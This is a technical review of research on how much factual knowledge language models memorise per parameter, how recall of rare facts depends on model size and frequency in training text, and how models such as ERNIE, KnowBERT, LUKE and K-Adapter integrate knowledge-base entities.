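Three other studies reported results that look hard to reconcile with 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, estimated that a model would need 1 trillion parameters to memorise Wikidata. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, reported that the width a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

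| Study | Training data | Exposures | What counts as stored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 or 100 | Bits, from the probabilities of the right values | 2 or 1 bits per parameter |
| Morris and colleagues | Strings of random tokens | Tens of thousands or more for a set that just fills the model | Bits, from the probabilities of all tokens | About 3.6 bits per parameter |
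| Lu and colleagues | Wikidata triples | 100 | At least 95% of facts exactly right | 1,000 billion parameters for 15 billion triples |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random triples | Up to 40,000 | Every fact right | 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter for all but small datasets |

Morris and colleagues set out to measure how much information a model can memorise, whether or not it consists of facts. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of random strings until the number of memorised bits stopped rising. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048, so every token carried 11 bits and there was no grammar to learn. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

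No experiment has isolated why the 3.6-bit figure is higher than 2. Longer training can't be the whole reason, because Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and got 2.2 bits at most. Fixed wording can't be the whole reason either, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored slightly less when each biography's wording never varied. The kind of data probably matters, because a biography uses dozens of tokens to convey 48 bits and the model has to look up the right value from a name. It makes sense to treat 3.6 bits as a limit on raw memorisation and 2 bits as the better guide for facts.

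Lu and colleagues' figure for Wikidata works out at about 67 parameters per triple. In the biographies, an attribute contains 8 bits of information on average, so at 100 exposures it takes up only about 8 parameters. One likely reason for the gap is that the object of a Wikidata triple can be any of millions of entities, or a long identification number, which takes far more bits to store than one of 200 cities. The Wikidata test was also stricter, since it gave no credit for a partly remembered name.

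The Wikidata figure is also extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest model in the study had 308 million parameters outside its embedding table, about 3,000 times fewer than the estimate. More training would reduce the number of parameters needed, because in a parallel experiment with company records, the number of memorised facts kept rising until about 1,000 passes over the data. The 15 billion triples also average about 125 per Wikidata item, so the count probably includes labels and other bookkeeping that people wouldn't ask a model about.

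Basareh and colleagues asked how small a model can be and still get every fact right. They used single-layer Transformers and tuned the training settings separately for each dataset. A model needed vectors of about 3 numbers to memorise 45 facts, and only 19 numbers to memorise 49,920. The number of parameters outside the embedding table grew from fewer than 200 to 4,617, so each of them seems to account for about 150 bits.

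The embedding table explains this result. Every entity in this experiment had its own token, so each new entity added a vector to the table, which held 99% of all parameters at the largest size. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that an entity's vector can contain its answers side by side, with one block for each relation, so that the rest of the network only has to pick out the right block. Including the table's parameters in the count brings the result back to about 2 bits per parameter.

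The same seems to hold when the table is small. Basareh and colleagues also arranged 9,216 facts as 96 entities with 96 relations, which required vectors of 45 numbers. Most of the parameters were outside the table, and the same count gives about 1.8 bits per parameter. Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary and represent most names with several shared tokens, so they can't give every entity its own vector.

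The two studies differ on whether a fact that follows from another takes extra capacity to learn. Lu and colleagues found that learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back, took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues found savings for relations that hold in both directions, such as "sibling of", but only when they tuned more training settings than just the learning rate and batch size. The extra capacity use that Lu and colleagues observed may therefore be due partly to how they trained their models, although the two studies used different kinds of relation.

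### From invented facts to real ones

Real facts are partly predictable, so it is hard to measure how much information they contain. Lu and colleagues' models could sometimes predict the longitude of a company that was not in their training data, because its name included a region. A fact that a model can partly predict takes fewer bits to store than the number of possible answers would suggest.

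Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain about 20 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit into 7 billion parameters. The word count is based on published figures, but the bit count is a guess of less than 0.7 bits per word. Lu and colleagues' estimate for Wikidata suggests that it would need more parameters than that. Nobody has measured how many bits either collection would need.

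Invented facts are also tidier than real ones, because each has one correct value that never changes and no other text contradicts it. In most of these experiments every fact also appears equally often, whereas in real text a few facts appear constantly and most are rare. A model of 7 billion parameters won't store close to 14 billion bits of useful facts if most of the facts in its corpus appear fewer than 100 times and must share its capacity with everything else it has to learn.

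Tests on rare facts show what released models have retained from their training text. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses the number of facts a model states correctly to estimate how many parameters it has when its developer has not disclosed this.

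## How well do released models know rare facts?

Because real facts differ so much in frequency, a released model's score depends heavily on which facts a test asks about.

### Why extra text adds less and less

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe the distribution of knowledge in web text as a steep power law, in which frequency falls with rank:

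frequency of the k-th most common fact ∝ 1 / k^a

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated the exponent a at 1.23 by counting scholarly works on 65,026 concepts. With this exponent, a concept ten times further down the ranking has about one seventeenth as many works.

Suppose, as a simplification, that a is 1 and that a corpus contains 10 million facts, the most common of which appears 10 million times. A model that needs 100 exposures to learn a fact would learn the 100,000 most common ones, which make up 72% of all mentions. It could then answer 72% of questions if people ask about each fact in proportion to how often texts mention it. Ten times as much text would mostly repeat facts the model already knew. It would raise the number of facts learned to a million, but the 900,000 new ones rarely come up, so the model could still answer only 86% of questions.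 Answering the remaining 14% would take another tenfold increase in text.

Real corpora are even less favourable than the example. In the example, exposures add up however far apart they are, but Chang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues found that a model may never learn facts below a certain frequency. The example also depends on developers finding ten times as much text.

### Counting documents and page views

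Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how large models' accuracy on a fact depends on how often it appears in their training text. They ran an entity linker over 2.1 terabytes of training text to count, for each test question, the documents that mention both the entity in the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

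These counts overstate exposure. When the researchers checked documents for 300 questions by hand, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves. To test cause and effect directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus, then deleted all documents relevant to a sample of questions and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions with few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly either.

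Kandpal and colleagues expected only small gains from collecting five times as much text. Adding different sources seemed no better, because facts that were rare in one corpus were usually rare in the others. Across five corpora, the rank correlations between document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the trend implied that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy. That is over five million times the size of the largest model they tested, so the figure only indicates how flat the trend was.

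Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that is easier to obtain, the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. This let them include GPT-3, whose training text is not public. They made the PopQA test by turning about 14,000 Wikidata triples into questions. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%. Some correct answers were probably guesses, since accuracy on questions about a subject's country was high even for obscure subjects.

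Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models were clearly better at rare facts, but Mallen and colleagues found that greater size helped mainly with popular ones.

### Seven grades of obscurity

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li, helps explain the difference. It tests models on 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. Many of the harder ones come from Wikidata, such as the year a museum opened, and others ask for a computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. The grades are based on six reference models, ordered from small to very large. A question's grade is the position of the first model that answers it correctly, or 7 if none does.

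| Grade | First reference model to answer | Parameters | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed | 7.7 |
| 7 | none | – | 2.2 |

The last column comes from 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Average accuracy over the seven grades rises by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models (R² = 0.91).

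Size therefore helps most with facts that are slightly too hard for a smaller model. It helps little with facts that nearly all models get right or that hardly any do. For the models of 2022, many of the least popular PopQA subjects were probably in the latter group. Part of this pattern results from the method, because the reference models' answers define the grades. The steady rise of the average also depends on the choice of reference models, whose sizes are spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. A test with more questions in grade 7 would show a smaller gain.

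Newer models did not do significantly better than older ones of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points per month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points per month. The first result is relevant to the value of extra text because developers have trained recent models on much more of it. But the study compared models by release date, not by amount of training text, and the upper end of the interval would still be a gain of about 4 points a year.

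Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, re-analysed the first version of the study and found the same lack of progress across release dates in every variant they tried. They also found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code penalised wrong answers differently from how the paper described. Correcting both problems reduced the estimated size of GPT-5.5, a closed model, from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Bojie Li accepted the criticism, removed the penalty and many of the faulty questions, and now gives a range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The test is thus a poor way to estimate the size of a closed model, but the link between size and accuracy in open models still holds.

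*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also shows why an entity's popularity is an imperfect measure of how often texts state a particular fact about it. For obscure entities with Wikipedia articles in at most five languages, models were right about names 30% of the time and about founding or opening years 26% of the time. For entities with articles in 16 or more languages, the figures were 73% and 47%. Texts mention a famous bridge thousands of times but seldom give the year it opened. Models did better than expected on the founding years of journals and worse on those of towns, perhaps because a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its article.

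The test counts a refusal as a wrong answer, which makes models look less knowledgeable than they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, 51.1%. On questions of grade 5, the older model declined to answer 15% of the time and the newer one 85%, so the newer model may well know most of the same facts.

### A formula for size and frequency

Smith and colleagues combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. The verification service SourceVerify looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the records it found. Another model judged whether the reference was relevant. Multiplying the two scores gives a quality score between 0 and 1, with 0 for a reference that the model made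 up.

For the 16 dense models, those without experts, the best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

- P is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase adds 1.48 to the sum in brackets.
- S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly literature. It stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. A tenfold increase adds 0.46.
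- The constant −5.19 sets the starting point. Quality reaches 0.5 when the two other terms add up to 5.19.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. It is steepest in the middle, so extra size or frequency matters most when a model gets about half of the details right.

The formula gives these values for the most common and the rarest topic:

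| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Rural school dropout (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

By this formula, making a model ten times larger improves its references as much as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works. Exposure could still matter a lot, because a new paper on a topic usually brings new facts instead of repeating old ones, so the number of works grows much faster than the number of times texts cite any one of them. Citation counts are a closer measure of exposure, and larger models evidently recall more of the less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

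The smallest models mostly filled in a template. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references for political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years.

Smith and colleagues explain the formula by interference. A model stores more facts than its vectors have dimensions, so the facts overlap, and recalling one also brings up traces of others. More exposures strengthen a fact's signal, and a larger model has more room to keep facts apart. This idea motivated the shape of the curve, but the data don't rule out other explanations.

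The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone accounts for 42%. Much of the rest comes from differences in training, and models of the same size differed by up to 0.23 in quality. The study compares finished models and existing topics, so it can't prove that frequency causes better recall, although Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment supports this. Because Smith co-founded SourceVerify, the other four authors checked its verdicts against human ratings. SourceVerify never marked an invented reference as real, but it failed to confirm 17 real ones that contained errors.

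On the rarest topic, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size, scored 0.43. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as this model has, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both estimates are long extrapolations from models with at most 405 billion parameters.

### Stored but not recalled

All these tests count a wrong answer as missing knowledge, but the model may have stored the fact and failed to produce it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

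To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence in one test and answer a question about the fact in the other. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on at least one test. To test recall, they asked four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two asked, in different words, where Oasis first played, and two asked the reverse, which band first played at the Boardwalk. They counted the fact as recalled only if more than half of the model's answers to each question were right.

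By this measure, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34%. Larger models stored many more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% with 1 billion parameters to 23% with 27 billion. As the models grew, failures of recall made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The difference between rare and popular facts was also mostly in recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It directly recalled 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. Thinking, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, raised recall by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones.

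The test is stricter on recall than on storage, which widens the gap between them. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once on either storage task, but it counts as recalled only if the model succeeds on all four questions. The storage tasks also supply about 100 words of context on average, and a strong model may sometimes guess the answer from that context, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

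Failures on reverse questions are especially hard to interpret. Calderon and colleagues found that models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they could choose from a list of answers, and take this as a sign that the models had stored the link in both directions. But with "Oasis" on the list, a model can use the fact in its original direction, from the band to the club. Lu and colleagues found that each direction takes up its own capacity, which suggests that the reverse link may really be missing. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) finds that models store facts partly by task format, so a model could likewise lack a fact when answering a question but have it when completing a sentence.

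Other evidence supports the idea of hidden knowledge. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) restricts a model's output to a list of possible entities and finds that ordinary answers understate what models know. In *LUMOS* (2026), Ye, Kim and colleagues tested OLMo 2, whose training text is public, on entities whose names occur exactly once in that text. The models answered 54% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while simple classifiers that used the models' internal vectors scored 84%. The gap was smaller for larger models. The two scores may have different chance levels, so the gap doesn't show how many facts the models knew but failed to give.

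Storage still seems to be the main limit for more obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, thinking raised accuracy by only 2.3 points on average. It helped most in grades 3 and 4 and not at all in grade 7, where no model answered more than 28% of questions correctly.

A model can give the common version of a fact but omit a rarer one. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,094 questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The pages came from text that a quality filter would normally remove from a training corpus. The three best of 32 models failed outright on fewer than 3% of questions but gave both versions for only 50–52%. The low failure rate is weak evidence about rare facts, because the researchers kept only questions whose answers also appeared in independent, authoritative sources.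 A model that gives only one date may also have stored the other.

How much extra text helps therefore depends on why a model gets a fact wrong. If the model has never stored the fact, developers can add documents that state it often enough, or train a larger model. If it has stored the fact but can't recall it, another copy of the same Wikipedia article is unlikely to help much. Calderon and colleagues suggest adding question-and-answer pairs to the training text or improving recall in later training. More varied wording may also help, as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies.

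## How are knowledge-base entities linked into a Transformer?

When a fact is too rare for a model to learn from text, a developer can try to supply it from a knowledge base by adding an entity's embedding to the network wherever the text mentions that entity. ERNIE, built at Tsinghua University and Huawei, works this way. (Sun and colleagues gave the same name to a different model at about the same time.) ERNIE needs software that finds entities in text, a vector for each entity, and layers that combine these vectors with the token vectors.

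### Finding the entities

For pre-training, Zhang and colleagues linked English Wikipedia to Wikidata, which gave them 140 million entity mentions in about 4.5 billion tokens. They discarded sentences with fewer than three entities. Most of their test sentences had no entity links, so they added them with TAGME, a linker for short texts that Ferragina and Scaiella (2010) describe in *Fast and accurate annotation of short texts with Wikipedia pages*.

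TAGME relies on links made by Wikipedia's editors. If an editor links the word "Mexico" to the page of the Mexican football team, that page becomes one possible meaning of "Mexico". Ferragina and Scaiella collected about 3 million such link texts, in which "Mexico" pointed to 154 different pages. For the sentence "Diego Maradona won against Mexico", TAGME scores each candidate page by how closely it relates to the candidates for the other names. Two pages count as closely related if many of the same Wikipedia pages link to both, which should favour the football team over the country. TAGME then drops links that don't fit the topic, such as those for "won" and "against".

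On short texts, TAGME reached an F1 score of about 78%. F1 combines precision (P), the share of a system's answers that are right, with recall (R), the share of the right answers that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

### Turning triples into vectors

ERNIE's entity vectors come from TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. The training program starts with a random vector for each entity and each relation, and adjusts them until subject plus relation lands near object for true triples. At each step it takes a true triple (s, r, o) and makes a false one (s′, r, o′) by replacing either the subject or the object with a random entity. The loss compares the two:

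loss = max(0, γ + d(s + r, o) − d(s′ + r, o′))

Here d is the distance between two points and γ is a margin. The loss is zero when the false triple's distance is at least γ greater than the true triple's.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. "Blowin' in the Wind" is at (0.8, 0.6), the relation "composer" is (−0.8, 0.4), and Dylan is at (0, 1). Adding "composer" to the song gives (0, 1), which is Dylan's vector. If Joni Mitchell is at (−0.6, 0.8), the false triple that names her as the composer has a distance of 0.63. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1 + 0 − 0.63 = 0.37, so training moves the vectors to increase the gap between the true and false triples. The program also keeps every entity vector at length one, because otherwise it could reduce the loss just by making the vectors longer.

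Zhang and colleagues represented each entity with a TransE vector of 100 numbers and kept these vectors fixed while they trained ERNIE. The vectors covered a sample of Wikidata with 5,040,986 entities and 24.3 million triples, or fewer than five triples per entity on average.

### Combining entities with words

ERNIE has 12 layers, like the smaller BERT, and starts from BERT's parameters. The first six are ordinary Transformer layers that process only text. Each of the upper six layers first applies self-attention to the tokens and, separately, to the entities. It then combines each linked token with its entity:

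h = g(W₁w + W₂e + b₁)

new token vector = g(W₃h + b₂)

new entity vector = g(W₄h + b₃)

Here w is the token's vector, with 768 numbers, and e is the entity's vector, with 100. The matrices W₁ and W₂ convert both to the same length so that the layer can add them. The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. The result, h, contains information from the token and the entity, and the layer uses it to compute a new vector for each. For a token without an entity, the layer leaves out W₂e and computes only a new token vector.

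ERNIE keeps BERT's training tasks and adds one in which the model has to match each linked token to its correct entity. Training hides 15% of the links and replaces the entity in another 5% with a random one, to prepare the model for mentions that a linker misses or links wrongly. Choosing among all 5 million entities would take too much computing, so the model chooses only among those linked in the same passage. At the average rate of links, a full passage of 256 tokens contains about eight.

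### One sentence through the network

In Zhang and colleagues' full example, the sentence about Dylan and his 1962 song continues with a second "wrote", for the memoir *Chronicles: Volume One* and the year 2004. Assuming that the table includes all three entities, ERNIE processes the sentence as follows:

1. The linker attaches Dylan's entity to the token "Bob", and the song and the book to the first tokens of their titles. ERNIE attaches an entity only to the first token of its name.
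2. The six text layers mix context into the token vectors. If the titles are unfamiliar, the two uses of "wrote" still look much alike.
3. In the first fusion layer, self-attention mixes the three entity vectors with one another. The layer then adds Dylan's vector to "Bob" and the other two to the titles.
4. In the next layer, self-attention among the tokens can carry this information to "wrote". The first "wrote" can now take on the sense of composing a song and the second that of writing a book.
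5. After the last fusion layer, a small classifier uses the token vectors for a task such as naming the relation between Dylan and the song.

ERNIE receives no vectors for relations, but the entity vectors contain some information about them. In TransE, subtracting the song's vector from Dylan's should give roughly the vector for the relation "composer", and subtracting the book's vector from Dylan's should give roughly the vector for "author". The network could in principle learn to use such differences.

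### What ERNIE gained

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ERNIE and BERT, training both further on examples of a particular task. One task was entity typing, in which the model labels a name in a sentence with types such as person or location. On the Open Entity test, BERT had an F1 of 73.56 and ERNIE 75.56. On FIGER, which has 113 types, BERT gave exactly the right labels to 52.04% of names and ERNIE to 57.19%, a difference of only about 29 names in a test set of 563.

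The other task was relation classification, in which the model names the relation between two marked entities in a sentence. F1 rose from 66.00 to 67.97 on TACRED and from 84.89 to 88.32 on FewRel. The sentences in FewRel express Wikidata facts, so Zhang and colleagues removed those facts from the knowledge base before training. The gain on FewRel therefore couldn't have come from having the answers in the knowledge base. ERNIE's entity vectors more likely helped by indicating what kind of thing each name refers to.

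All four tests give the model the relevant sentence. The scores show that entity vectors help it interpret text, but not whether it could answer a closed-book factual question.

On FewRel, leaving out the entity vectors during fine-tuning lowered ERNIE's score to 85.79, removing about three quarters of its gain over BERT. Keeping the vectors but skipping the pre-training task of restoring entity links lowered it to 85.62. The vectors evidently helped little until the network had learned to match them with text. Feeding the model random entities would be a stricter test of whether it uses the facts themselves.

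### KnowBERT: a linker inside the network

ERNIE links all entities before the network processes the text. *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) introduced KnowBERT, which does most of the linking inside the network, using a component added between layers 10 and 11 of the smaller BERT model.

A fixed dictionary first proposes stretches of text that may be names, with up to 30 candidate entities for each and a null option for "no entity". For "Washington", the candidates might be the man, the state and the city. The component builds a vector m for the mention from its tokens and from the other mentions in the text. A small network then scores each candidate from two numbers: the match m·e between the mention and the candidate's vector e, and an estimate of how often the name refers to that candidate in general. The component drops candidates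 with low scores, converts the remaining scores into weights with a softmax, and averages the vectors:

entity information = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

If the man gets a weight of 0.9 and the state 0.1, the network receives a weighted average that mostly reflects the man, and an uncertain link does less damage than an outright wrong one. The component adds this average to the mention's vector. Every token in the text can then attend to every mention, whereas ERNIE adds the entity directly only to the first token of its name.

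Peters and colleagues first trained the linker on news articles in which people had marked the correct entities. They then trained the whole network, except for the entity vectors, on a mixture of those articles and ordinary text. When the training program hid a word, it usually also hid the candidates for any name containing that word, because those candidates would have revealed it.

KnowBERT's table holds a 300-number vector for each of about 470,000 Wikipedia entities. These vectors were computed from the text of Wikipedia pages, without using triples. Peters and colleagues also tried vectors computed from Wikidata relations, but early results were no better. A second version of KnowBERT uses WordNet, a database of word senses and the relations between them, and a third uses both Wikipedia and WordNet.

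To test factual recall, Peters and colleagues turned 90,000 Wikidata triples into sentences such as "Adidas was founded by Adolf Dassler" and hid either the subject or the object. They scored each model by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 when the right token ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. The smaller BERT scored 0.09 and the larger one 0.11. KnowBERT scored 0.26 with Wikipedia entities, 0.22 with WordNet, and 0.31 with both. WordNet has few entries for companies or people, so facts about entities can't explain most of the gain.

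KnowBERT with both sources scored 76.1 on Open Entity, slightly above ERNIE, and 71.5 on TACRED, 3.5 points above ERNIE. The TACRED comparison is uneven because Peters and colleagues also gave KnowBERT the types of the two marked entities.

### Entities as Experts: vectors learned from text

ERNIE and KnowBERT both take their entity vectors from another method and keep them fixed. *Entities as Experts* (Févry, Baldini Soares and colleagues, 2020) instead trained the vectors together with the rest of the model, starting with random vectors of 256 numbers for the million entities that Wikipedia links to most often.

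The model has 12 Transformer layers, with the entity table between the fourth and the fifth. After the fourth layer, a small classifier marks where each mention begins and ends. The network then links each mention to entities without a dictionary of names. It turns the vectors of the mention's first and last tokens into a query, compares the query with all the entity vectors, and adds a weighted average of the 100 best matches to the text's vectors.

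The model learns together to find mentions, match them to entities, and fill in hidden words. Wikipedia's hyperlinks supply the correct entity for 12% of the mentions. For the rest, the model learns which entities to use only from whether they help it predict hidden words. The training program also hides 20% of mentions completely, so the model has to work out names such as "Charles Darwin" from the context.

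Each time Wikipedia mentions Darwin, training can adjust Darwin's vector to improve the model's predictions. The vector so accumulates information about him from the text, and the knowledge base contributes only the list of entities and the links.

Févry and colleagues also tested the older TransE vectors in their own model, with 200,000 entities. With these vectors fixed, the model identified 49.7% of hidden entities and answered 24.2% of TriviaQA questions. When it could adjust the vectors, starting from random values gave 63.0% and 30.9%, and starting from TransE gave 63.1% and 30.6%, so the triples brought almost no lasting benefit on these two tests. They helped slightly with entity typing, where F1 was 75.1 when starting from TransE and 74.5 when starting from random values.

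### LUKE: entities as tokens

*LUKE* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2020) adds entities to the input of the network's first layer, alongside the words. It starts from RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with 355 million parameters and much more training text. For the sentence "Beyoncé lives in Los Angeles", the input is the ordinary tokens plus one entity token for Beyoncé and one for Los Angeles. Each entity token also has a vector for its position in the sentence. For Los Angeles, this is the average of the position vectors for "Los" and "Angeles".

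All these tokens pass through the same layers, and self-attention connects them. In ordinary self-attention, each token produces a query, and how well that query matches another token determines how much information flows between them. LUKE uses four different query matrices, for word to word, word to entity, entity to word, and entity to entity. Yamada and colleagues lacked the resources to run pre-training twice, so they trained the three new matrices only during fine-tuning. With these matrices, the Open Entity score rose from 77.9 to 78.2 and the TACRED score from 72.2 to 72.7.

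In pre-training, LUKE predicts hidden words and entities. It chooses each hidden entity from a table of the 500,000 entities that Wikipedia links to most often. Like Févry and colleagues, Yamada and colleagues took the correct entities from hyperlinks and used no triples.

After training, LUKE can work without a linker. The user marks a name, and LUKE gives it the blank entity token that stood for hidden entities in pre-training. The network then builds a vector for the name from the context. Yamada and colleagues used blank or task-specific tokens in four of their five tests, including Open Entity and TACRED. LUKE's gains on those four tests, such as its 78.2 against RoBERTa's 76.2 on Open Entity, can't come from looking up particular entities in the table.

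Only the reading test SQuAD used named Wikipedia entities. LUKE answered 89.8% of its questions exactly right, compared with 89.2% when given no entities and 88.9% for RoBERTa. When Yamada and colleagues trained RoBERTa for another 200,000 steps on the same Wikipedia text, its score rose by only 0.2 points, so extra text accounts for little of LUKE's gain.

### K-Adapter: small modules beside a frozen model

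Changing all of a model's parameters to add knowledge can damage what it has already learned. In *K-Adapter*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) avoided this by freezing RoBERTa and training small modules beside it, called adapters, with about 42 million parameters each. An adapter takes in RoBERTa's vectors at three depths and processes them with its own Transformer layers. The task's classifier then receives the outputs of both RoBERTa and the adapter.

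K-Adapter uses a factual adapter instead of an entity table. The adapter learns from 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences that other researchers had matched with Wikidata triples. Given "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu" and the two names, it has to choose the relation "place of birth" from 430 options. A second adapter learns grammar by predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on. Developers can train further adapters without changing the existing ones. RoBERTa's parameters stay fixed while the adapters are trained, but when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the system for a task, they kept the adapters fixed and updated RoBERTa.

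On Open Entity, the factual adapter raised F1 from 76.23 to 77.53. An untrained adapter of the same design scored 76.17, so the extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement. On TACRED, the grammar adapter scored 71.96 and the factual adapter 71.89, while RoBERTa scored 71.25. At least on that test, an adapter can help without adding facts about entities.

The factual adapter also raised RoBERTa's score on the T-REx part of LAMA from 27.1 to 29.1. The adapter's training sentences also come from T-REx, so it may have seen some of the answers.

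### Where each model keeps its knowledge

| Model | Entity table | Ordinary parameters | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 5 million fixed vectors, from Wikidata triples | What BERT learned, and how to combine entities with text | Linker and table |
| KnowBERT (Wikipedia version) | 470,000 fixed vectors, from Wikipedia text | What BERT learned, and how to choose among candidates | Dictionary of names and table |
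| Entities as Experts | 1 million vectors, trained with the model | Patterns of language, and how to find and link mentions | Table |
| LUKE | 500,000 vectors, trained with the model | What RoBERTa learned, and how to build a vector for any marked name | Marked names; links and table only if the task uses named entities |
| K-Adapter | None | What RoBERTa learned, plus relations or grammar in the adapters | Adapters |

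The two tests that most of these models share give the following F1 scores:

| Model | Built on | Open Entity | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | – | 73.6 | 66.0 |
| ERNIE | BERT | 75.6 | 68.0 |
| KnowBERT (both sources) | BERT | 76.1 | 71.5 |
| RoBERTa | – | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| K-Adapter (factual) | RoBERTa | 77.5 | 71.9 |
| LUKE | RoBERTa | 78.2 | 72.7 |

RoBERTa matches KnowBERT and beats ERNIE without any added entities, but it is about three times as large as the BERT model those two build on. On Open Entity, each method improves on its own starting model by 1.3 to 2.5 points.

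Researchers still use these designs with large language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on how graphs can help such models, lists adapters and KnowBERT's component among the current options. *Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (2025) describes a system that uses a small trained layer to convert a fixed entity vector, then places the result next to the question's token embeddings. The system receives the right entity with each question, so it doesn't have to do the linking itself. *Beyond Prefixes* (2025) adds attention layers to a frozen language model so that each token can draw on facts from the part of the knowledge graph around an entity. It uses this design to fill in missing triples.

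### Wrong links

A model that relies on named entities can receive information about the wrong entity. Févry and colleagues checked 100 TriviaQA questions by hand and found that 13 had at least one wrong link. Accuracy on these 13 was even lower than on questions without names. One question asked which early aviator flew a plane called Jason. The model linked "Jason" to the hero of Greek myth and answered "Icarus". Another question misspelled the Suzuki Jimny as "Jimmy", and the model linked the name to a different car maker. With the spelling corrected, the model found the right link and the right answer.

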